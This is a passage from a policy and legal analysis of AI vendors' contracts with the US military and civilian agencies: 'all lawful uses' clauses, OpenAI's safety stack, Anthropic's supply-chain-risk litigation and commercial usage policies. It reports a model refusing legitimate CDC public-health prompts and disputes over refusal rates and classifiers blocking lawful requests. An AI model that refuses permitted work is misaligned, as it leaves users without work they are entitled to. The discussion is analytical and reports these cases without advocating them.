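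Software is better suited to enforcing free-standing restrictions than restrictions tied to outside law. A vendor can roughly enforce a ban on tracking named Americans by looking for names, phone numbers and repeated questions about location, without deciding what any statute means. OpenAI says its safety stack includes its red lines, which are free-standing. The stack may therefore block uses that are permitted by the clauses in OpenAI's contract that depend on outside law.

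A content filter can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The prompts may have been about dangerous germs, which the agency studies but a would-be attacker might also ask about. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow uses that fitted "the CDC's mission and expertise".

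That solution takes account of who the customer is, which a filter cannot detect from the prompt alone. But looser settings for an agency may also help an employee with bad intentions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently, but the government's lawyers repeatedly referred to the incident in their case against the company.

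### When a control blocks a lawful use

Suppose an officer asks OpenAI's model to rank enemy radar sites for an airstrike, which the officer will then approve or reject. The law and the published clauses allow this, but a classifier that detects weapons targeting blocks the request. Tillipman asks which provision prevails in such a case, the permission for all lawful uses or OpenAI's control of its safety stack.

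OpenAI can argue that its technical controls do not conflict with the contract. The contract provides that the Department "may use" the system for all lawful purposes, but permission to use a product is not a promise that the product will do whatever the buyer asks. The Department could answer that a classifier blocks uses the system could otherwise perform, so using one to block lawful requests would take back part of what the contract permits.

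The Department's answer is persuasive unless the contract also gives OpenAI the right to block requests. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, and a specific term to that effect would probably prevail over the general permission. However, the phrase comes from OpenAI's announcement and does not appear in the contract clauses it has quoted. OpenAI might also rely on the words "well-established safety and oversight protocols" in the opening sentence, but these are too vague to help much. The parties could have avoided the problem by stating that blocking a request is not a breach, even if the request is lawful.

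Until a court or the parties settle the question, whoever operates the technical control can enforce its own reading of the contract. Under a purely contractual limit, the Department can use the model as it thinks best, and the vendor has to object afterwards. If OpenAI runs a classifier that blocks the request, the Department is the one that has to object. This gives the vendor the government's usual advantage of interpreting the contract first, which helps explain why the Department cares about refusals as well as contract terms. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memorandum as covering both, and the draft clause for civilian purchases also targets refusals.

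Commercial pressure also limits how much a vendor can block. Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. Google agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request, which puts it in a weaker position than the one OpenAI describes. If Google has to loosen a filter on request, the filter may still catch mistakes and misuse by individual employees, but it cannot stop the Department's leadership.

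The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes blocking controls riskier for a vendor. The majority found that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the Department "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under that reasoning, the Department might treat a classifier as a supply-chain risk for blocking a use the Department believes the contract allows. OpenAI would have a good defense if the Department had agreed to the classifier in writing.

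Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Henderson dissented, interpreting the statute as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. A vendor that openly discloses its controls would be safe under her reading. The majority's reading may not be final. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

### The dispute over refusal rates

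The disputed version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had signed that wording, the Department could have treated frequent refusals as a failure to deliver what it had bought, even if no clause on permitted uses mentioned refusals.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something less drastic. If a commercial model refuses 200 out of 1,000 typical military requests and the Department's version refuses only 10, those 10 could all be requests that would cross OpenAI's red lines. The CDC's experience shows why an agency might reasonably want fewer refusals. But Khlaaf had reason to worry, because "minimal" sets no number and the readable text makes no exception for the red lines.

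OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording, but the government's account of the document kept changing. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer withdrew the initial confirmation that this one was the signed version. Trevor Tiedeman, a Department official, then suggested that someone had got their "wires crossed" and promised a full explanation, but stopped responding. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point.

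The Department's eventual denial covered only its "active" contracts with OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out an earlier one that a later amendment replaced. OpenAI's denial is broader, because the company says it has never agreed to such language. The signed P00003 would show whether that is true, but neither side appears to have released it by early December. Even if OpenAI is right, the redacted text on Mission Models in the February amendment could set a standard for refusals using different wording.

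### Whether cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI makes a separate argument about weapons that does not depend on refusals. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning the model runs on the weapon itself, while its agreement covers only the cloud. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement itself limits deployment to "cloud networks". If so, the cloud limit is a free-standing restriction. No law prevents the Department from installing a language model on a drone, so the limit adds a constraint that the Department cannot remove by revising Directive 3000.09.

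The restriction rules out using OpenAI's model in some important weapons. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that loses contact with the data center can no longer use the model to find targets. An interceptor that has a fraction of a second to react cannot wait for a distant server either. But the Department may not want a large language model for these jobs. The Intercept noted that in August the New York Times described fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips, which can work without OpenAI.

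Hosting a model in a data center does not stop it from choosing targets for weapons elsewhere. A surveillance drone could send video to the data center, where the model picks out a vehicle that matches its instructions. Ordinary software could then pass the coordinates to a missile battery, which fires without anyone's approval. If the missile needs 20 minutes to reach the vehicle, a delay of a few seconds at the data center hardly matters. The D.C. Circuit described a similar sequence for Claude, in which the model identifies a military target, determines that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches the strike.

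Such an arrangement would not necessarily need a new kind of network, since classified networks already handle mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Jerusalem Post. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system also does not require the software to be inside the weapon. OpenAI's claim that the cloud "would not permit" fully autonomous weapons is therefore too strong. Cloud hosting rules out weapons that must work without a connection or react almost instantly, but not connected weapons that can tolerate a delay.

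Hosting may help OpenAI more by letting it monitor requests. A classifier could detect a steady stream of drone images with instructions to find vehicles, and OpenAI could ask what the Department was doing. But a request to find the tanks in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst writing a report or directly to a missile battery. OpenAI could tell the difference only if it had a contractual right to learn what systems the Department has connected to the model, or staff with permission to inspect them.

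## What happened when a vendor asked for limits beyond the law

A vendor worried about a particular use would normally want a free-standing restriction, because it is easier to check and to build into software than a clause tied to law. By early 2026 the Department had decided not to accept such restrictions. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. The order doesn't bind vendors, who can still ask for restrictions, but the officials they negotiate with no longer have authority to leave the language out.

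This largely explains why vendors ended up with clauses tied to law. A flat ban on using a model in autonomous weapons conflicts with permission for every lawful use, because the law allows some of these weapons. A ban like OpenAI's is compatible with that permission because it applies only where a rule requires human control, so the vendor can include a clause on autonomous weapons without the Department giving up any lawful use.

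Anthropic is the only vendor that has publicly refused the Department's language. Its lawsuit put much of the negotiation on the record, including three months of emails.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

For two years the Department used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions without treating them as a security problem. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government.

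The Department first demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic that autumn, and Hegseth's memorandum later extended the term to every vendor. Officials also wanted the permission to cover the Department's contractors and subcontractors. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to autonomous warfare mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and to mass surveillance mainly because the law had not caught up with AI. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes",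 and that the company was not second-guessing how the Department runs its operations.

Suppliers routinely make the argument about reliability, and it weakens as the product improves. Anthropic could have agreed to lift the ban on weapons once Claude passed certain tests. Better models would not weaken the argument about outdated law, and might strengthen it. The Department also had less reason to defer to Anthropic about the law, because an AI company knows more than the military about how its model fails but has no special authority on what surveillance law should allow.

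### The dispute over a veto

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. But Hegseth added that the Department could choose from many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and that "would never hold any veto power" over it.

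A ban in a contract is not a veto in the usual sense, since nobody at the company has to approve anything. The Department's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a real veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for a use that crossed one of its red lines. Michael's memorandum on the company's risks described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

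The district court described the same remark as an offer to permit exceptions. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. Michael gave his account in a declaration dated 24 March, more than three months after the meeting and during the lawsuit. Amodei had said publicly in February that Anthropic had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

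Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, whether the remark was a concession depends on which rule it is compared with. Suppose 40 small drones approach a base at night, and people cannot choose targets fast enough to stop them. Under a flat ban, the commander may not let Claude direct the defenses. If Anthropic can grant exceptions by phone, the commander may use Claude after reaching someone who agrees, so the offer is less restrictive than the ban. But it is more restrictive than allowing any lawful use, because the commander has to ask a company for permission during an attack.

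The exception might be worse for the Department than the ban. A base that expects permission may have no other system ready when its call goes unanswered, whereas a base that knows it cannot use Claude will install something else. Both sides could have avoided the problem by writing the exceptions into the contract. Directive 3000.09 already does something similar by waiving the senior review for supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks.

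### From the deadline to the exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon after the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also forbade any business that works with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it had nothing to do with defense. The same day, the GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Treasury, the State Department and others soon followed.

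Michael gave the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, a claim the government later largely abandoned. He also wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The Department therefore believed that the two bans restricted it more than the law did, and it cared enough about keeping the lawful uses they covered to end the relationship. That decision is hard to explain if the bans merely restated existing law, though it does not prove that the Department planned any such use.

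Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft in an email that said, "I think we are very close here." He attached what appears to have been revised contract language and said he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter that day. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This deadline was separate from the one for adding "any lawful use" language.

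The government argued that the continued talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech. The district court concluded the opposite, finding that Hegseth publicly punished the company for criticizing the government while negotiators were still working toward a deal. The email is also consistent with the Department using the designation as leverage to get a better contract. That motive would weaken the claim of retaliation for speech, but it would not make the designation more credible as a finding that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

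The email shows that the two sides were close to agreeing on some wording about these subjects after OpenAI had announced its amendment on surveillance, but not which side had changed its position.

### The judgment in California

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that the case before the D.C. Circuit concerned section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code, while the California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10. Congress had required companies to take challenges under section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit. The California case also covered the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

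In 2010, Congress passed the provision that became section 3252, out of concern that a global technology industry left the Department's systems open to attack. The provision lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

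At a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff covered for the legal website Lawfare, both sides asked Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California for a final decision on the written record. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition and that the designation was arbitrary. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors. Section 3252 allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of which ones the Department had considered. The statute also did not allow Hegseth to make defense contractors stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

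Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing before imposing the penalties. Her main evidence of retaliation was the government's own language. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and Michael had complained in a memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was unconvinced, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years and Hegseth mentioned a designation only after the dispute became public.

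She noted another weakness in the government's position. Its lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude no matter what rights the contract gave the Department. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed the supposed risk, even though Hegseth had offered acceptance as the way to avoid the designation.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers and ruling for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

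### The judgment in Washington

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar its other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. Its definition of supply chain risk resembles the older one but covers "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

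The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation.

The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reprints parts of both opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson described the majority as reading the word to mean moving, arranging, operating or controlling a product, whatever the motive, as someone might manipulate a doorknob by turning it. Under this definition, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can create a supply chain risk.

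Henderson thought that both this definition and her own narrower one, which requires deliberate deception, were possible, but that the surrounding words favored hers. Her argument is strong, because "sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before the disputed word, and "otherwise" suggests that the word means something similar. The majority's reading has some support from "extract data", which is in the same list and need not be hostile, and from "any person", which is broader than the older statute's "adversary".

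In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The broad definition also makes it hard to say which suppliers are safe from exclusion, because every software company changes how its product works. The statute does require the agency to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable, but judges tend to defer to the government on these questions.

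Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic says it did not receive the formal determination of 3 March until 19 March. On 4 June, after the judges had heard the case, it told the court that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration. The majority nevertheless found that the Department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

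The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had given it a large award anyway. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Department acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term.

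The two courts used the same kind of argument but reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Lin inferred that the publicity was the cause, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without penalty. The majority in Washington inferred that the refusal was the cause, because Anthropic's advocacy had gone on just as long without penalty. But Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement, issued one day before the government acted, so the timing cannot show which was the cause. The insults in Hegseth's post support Lin's conclusion, while his repeated demand for access for "every LAWFUL purpose" supports the majority's.

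| | California judgment | D.C. Circuit judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Other measures reviewed | The order to all agencies and the ban on commercial dealings | None |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | Against Anthropic, with one dissent |
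| Cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Together they let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but they do not let it stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### Where the two cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California judgment.

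The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court grants one, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders the case.

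In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the final judgment of 27 August. The usual deadline is 60 days after judgment.

### What the judges left undecided

Both courts were reviewing what the government did to a vendor that refused the phrase "all lawful uses." Neither ruled on whether a clause tied to law constrains the Department or decided which forms of surveillance the phrase would permit, and neither had to interpret OpenAI's agreement. A vendor that accepted the phrase can therefore learn little about its own contract from either judgment.

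The courts also agreed that Anthropic had no right to the Department's business. Lin called the Department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her preliminary order had expressly allowed it to move to other providers. The D.C. Circuit went further and left the president and the secretary to weigh the risk that an overly constrained model fails during an operation against the risk that an unconstrained one invents targets.

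Whether the Department declines to buy from a vendor or excludes it matters a great deal for bargaining, because the vendor loses a contract in the first case but can lose far more in the second. Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance.

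Those estimates come from Anthropic, and Lin's orders prevented much of the damage. The government also kept working with the company on some projects. In April, news reports cited in the California judgment indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. But another vendor could not count on getting a quick court order or having a product the government wanted so badly.

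### The vendors that accepted

By the end of April, OpenAI and Google had accepted the Department's language, and so had xAI, according to a State Department official. The Department announced its agreements with eight AI companies on 1 May, two months before the deadline in Hegseth's memorandum. These agreements do not show that every AI contract in the Department contained the new language, since the memorandum also covers unclassified work.

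Once one capable vendor accepts the Department's terms, the others have less to gain by holding out. A vendor that insists alone on a ban on mass surveillance loses revenue without preventing the surveillance, because the Department can buy from its competitors. If every leading company had insisted on the ban, the Department would have had to accept it or use weaker models. This is a problem even for companies whose staff share Anthropic's concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were signing agreements with the Department.

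Vendors that jointly refused might violate antitrust law by agreeing on the terms they offer a customer, and the Department could fairly object to a handful of companies deciding together what the military may do. A statute would set the same limit for every vendor and avoid both problems.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The GSA's draft clause would bring the same approach to civilian agencies and would also bar refusals based only on a vendor's own policies. Suppose a benefits office asks a model to rate applicants' honesty from their social media posts, and no law forbids it. A vendor that bans social scoring could not enforce its ban through the contract, and if it had trained the model to refuse such requests, the refusal might breach the contract.

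A single clause could change the rules for many buyers at once through the GSA's catalogue. The justification is also weaker than in the military's case, because a refused request can endanger soldiers during an attack, while a benefits office can usually wait for a person to look at the problem or use other software. The draft would help agencies when a commercial model refuses their legitimate questions, but Anthropic solved that problem for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without a general ban on such refusals.

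It is unclear whether the GSA has adopted the clause or in what form. The OpenAI agreement it approved for federal buyers on 30 April still forbids uses that violate OpenAI's policies. So at the end of April, a civilian agency could still buy a model under the kind of restrictions that the Department no longer accepted.

### Whether a vendor can still bargain for more

The government argues that nobody has to buy a product with conditions attached, and that the military has better reasons than most customers to refuse them, since a contract dispute could leave it without a working tool in combat. It also argues that the Department needs to do more than stop buying directly from a vendor it distrusts. Claude had reached the military inside Palantir's Maven system, and other contractors had built it into their products. Excluding Anthropic from subcontracts as well keeps Claude from reaching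 the military through other companies.

Vendors accept most of this but object to what happened after the refusal. In October the trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. According to Law360, Anthropic warned in its petition that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Vendors can also point out that the Department could have protected itself in a less drastic way, by buying another model and telling its contractors to use it for military work. Anthropic had offered to help it do this.

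The vendors have the better argument on this point. Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Anthropic's refusal and the distrust that followed set it apart. If that is enough to justify an exclusion, the Department can treat almost any failed negotiation over an AI model's limits as a security matter. The D.C. Circuit's majority would answer that the distrust was reasonable, because Anthropic had shown that it wanted to prevent certain uses and could train a model to refuse them.

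A vendor can still ask for limits. OpenAI got its language on purchased data after signing, and Michael was close to an agreement with Anthropic a day after his department had excluded it. The Department may accept a narrow limit when it needs the product or wants to end a public argument. But a vendor that makes the limit a condition of the deal now risks more than the loss of one contract. A company that sells mainly to the military may be unable to take that risk, while one with mostly civilian customers can survive it.

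Whether a request conflicts with the memorandum depends on its form. A flat ban on a lawful use conflicts immediately, but a reference to Directive 3000.09 as it stood on a fixed date would not conflict unless the Department later loosened the directive. A vendor could also ask to see new legal opinions on surveillance or to have a neutral person settle disputes within days. These three alternatives would not give Anthropic the bans it wanted, but the Department could accept them all without giving up any use that is lawful today.

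## How such clauses work for companies and foreign governments

The Department interprets the rules that decide which uses of AI are lawful and writes some of them, while an insurance company can do neither. If clauses tied to outside law restrain insurance companies well, then the problem with the Department's agreements comes mostly from who the customer is rather than from the clauses themselves.

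A clause that requires customers to follow the law as it changes adds no constraint beyond the law itself, whoever the customer is. But ordinary commercial customers can't loosen the law themselves, and the vendor, rather than the customer, usually acts first when someone seems to have broken it.

### Five commercial policies

The big AI vendors all forbid illegal use in their standard terms, and all ban some legal uses too. The table compares the policies of OpenAI (in force since 20 November 2026), Anthropic, Microsoft, Google (*Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, 2024) and Meta (*Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*). Meta's policy covers its downloadable Llama 4 models but not its newer Muse models. Meta's September rules for apps on its AI glasses use wording about violating the law similar to that in the Llama 4 policy (Meta, 2026).

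| Vendor | Wording that depends on law | A free-standing restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "illicit activities, goods, or services" | Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces |
| Anthropic | "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" | Tracking people without their consent |
| Google | "violate applicable law or regulations" | Pornography |
| Microsoft | "prohibited by law, regulation, governmental order or decree" | Mining cryptocurrency |
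| Meta | "Violate the law or others' rights" | Military and warfare uses |

It is not always clear whether a restriction depends on outside law. Google bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but lists this ban under a heading about dangerous or illegal activities, so a customer might argue that lawful tracking is allowed. The preceding item weakens that argument because it bans using personal data without "legally-required consent", while the tracking item omits "legally-required".

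Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services avoids the problem with two bans, one on "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment" and one on persistently tracking a person without valid consent. If a landlord buys phone location records and has a model follow 50 named tenants for a month without their consent, in a country where this is legal, only the second ban applies. Anthropic's policy also forbids this, because its ban on tracking expressly includes "analysis of previously collected data". These commercial terms therefore restrict a landlord's use of purchased data more clearly than OpenAI's amended agreement restricts the Department's.

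Vendors can waive their own bans, but not statutes. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and Google may make one where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies to write in if the Llama terms prohibit their intended use. Under OpenAI's new policy, OpenAI must approve any national security, intelligence or police use, and all such customers must follow its principles, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance. The Department's own agreement may override this general policy.

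### What a vendor gains by forbidding illegal use

Suppose a debt collector uses a model to write threatening messages that break consumer protection law. A regulator might need two years to investigate and impose a fine. The vendor can act within a day of noticing, because the illegal use also breaches the contract. Microsoft may limit access to an AI service once it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken its rules. Under its general policy, Microsoft normally gives notice before suspending a service and suspends no more than is reasonably necessary. Anthropic may restrict or end access if it merely suspects a violation.

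Vendors are also in a good position to notice violations. Microsoft's terms let it run automated classifiers on its AI services to find them, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov for violations this way.

The vendor therefore interprets the law first, a role the Department usually has under its own AI contracts. The debt collector can only object afterwards, by appealing to the vendor or going to court. This makes the clause a much stronger restraint in practice, but the vendor will sometimes be wrong. A reviewer who knows little about debt collection law may cut off a firm that broke no rule, and the firm could lose weeks of business before anyone corrects the mistake.

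The clause also helps the vendor when someone else sues it. If a debtor sues over the messages, the vendor can show that it forbade them and try to recover its losses from the debt collector. The vendor can't use the contract to stop the debtor from suing, because the debtor never signed it.

Microsoft shifts much more liability to customers for dangerous uses. If a failure of the service could kill or injure someone, the customer must cover claims arising from that use, even claims that Microsoft was negligent, and the contract's usual caps on liability do not apply. The customer has this duty even if the use is legal.

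Microsoft's terms used to make the customer "solely responsible" for any AI agent it built, including the agent's compliance with the law. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), Microsoft dropped "solely" on 1 July, which makes it easier to argue that a fault lay in Microsoft's own templates. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes this as a minor clarification and lists another minor clarification to the same section a month later.

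### When the law becomes stricter

A clause that follows the law as it changes can also come to forbid more. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans some practices outright. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and include scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

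The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The regulation took effect on 27 July, but the bans apply only from 2 December 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Users break the bans only if they set out to make such material, but a company that puts a system on the market can break them unintentionally if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and the company has no adequate safeguards.

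Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells an editor for holiday photos, built on a model that Microsoft hosts, under a one-year subscription it bought in May 2026. Anyone can use the editor to make a fake nude of a classmate with a one-line prompt, and the start-up has done nothing to prevent it. Article 5 began to cover this product on 2 December, and so did the contract's ban on any use "prohibited by law", although nobody had amended the contract. If the contract had referred to the law as it stood in May, it would not have included the new prohibition.

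The start-up could not have stopped this change. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council, which represents the member states, added it to its negotiating position and the European Parliament proposed a similar ban. The Commission's original proposal did not include the ban.

In this example, though, the new law probably changed the contract less than it seems. Microsoft's code of conduct already banned non-consensual intimate content and required customers to put strong controls on what their applications produce, so the start-up was probably in breach before December. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also ban such content in their own policies, so on this subject the vendors' free-standing restrictions already prohibited much of what the moving reference now prohibits.

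The same regulation also loosened some rules, and a moving reference follows those changes too. The regulation postponed the act's core requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, the EU published the change nine days before the earliest of those requirements was due to apply. A vendor that expected its "applicable law" clause to bind customers to the requirements from August 2026 will have to wait at least 16 months. Private customers benefit from such changes even though they do not control them.

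Microsoft's contract combines several kinds of reference. For the Lisbon start-up, the acceptable use policy stays as it was when the subscription began, so the data-scraping ban Microsoft added in June does not apply until renewal. The start-up must follow each new version of the code of conduct immediately. The policy's ban on illegal use is most naturally read as following the law as it changes.

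Some vendors have copied parts of Article 5 of the EU AI Act into their own lists of banned uses. OpenAI bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", which closely tracks the act, and Microsoft wrote its code of conduct partly to align with the act. These copied rules add a constraint wherever local law permits the practice. A consultancy in Texas that advises only local clients may be outside the AI Act, but it still can't use OpenAI's models for this kind of prediction. OpenAI's ban would also remain if the EU repealed its own.

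Copying the AI Act's bans into a contract would matter even more for armed forces, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A clause forbidding whatever Article 5 forbids would not restrict a European defence ministry's military work, whereas a copied ban would, unless the vendor granted an exception.

The regulation gives vendors another reason to keep usage policies, because the European Union mentions "usage restrictions" among the safeguards that can help a company avoid breaking the new bans. A policy alone would hardly be enough, since the safeguards have to "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, which also takes filters or training.

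### Which country's law applies

A clause that forbids illegal use may not specify whose law it means. For example, a consultancy in Singapore might use an American vendor's model to judge from voice recordings whether call-centre staff in Lyon are bored or angry. Even if Singapore allows this, the EU's AI Act forbids it, and the act covers companies outside the EU when people use a system's output inside the EU.

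The consultancy could argue that Anthropic's phrase "in your jurisdiction" refers only to the law of Singapore. That argument is harder to make about Google's phrase "applicable law", because the AI Act's own terms cover the consultancy. A clause choosing California law for the contract would not resolve this, since it determines how a court interprets the contract, not which public rules bind the consultancy in France. Anthropic's policy also bans inferring people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is simpler because it does not depend on which country's law applies.

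Vendors can also treat customers differently depending on their location. Under terms that ConductAtlas tracks, European customers of Meta's paid model service contract with Meta's Irish company, while all others contract with its American parent. Meta does not license Llama 4 to companies based in the EU, which prevents many questions about European law from arising.

Local law can also forbid things it should not. In a country that criminalizes insulting the king, a journalist may break a vendor's terms by asking for help with an article criticizing him, even if she is never prosecuted. Microsoft's wording extends to a "governmental order or decree", so a ruler could quickly widen the ban by decree. Anthropic bans the use of its models to find content for a government to censor, but this rule does not protect a journalist whose request breaks local law.

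If the customer is the government itself, the same wording gives it control over its own restriction. A ministry can have its own government withdraw the relevant decree.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

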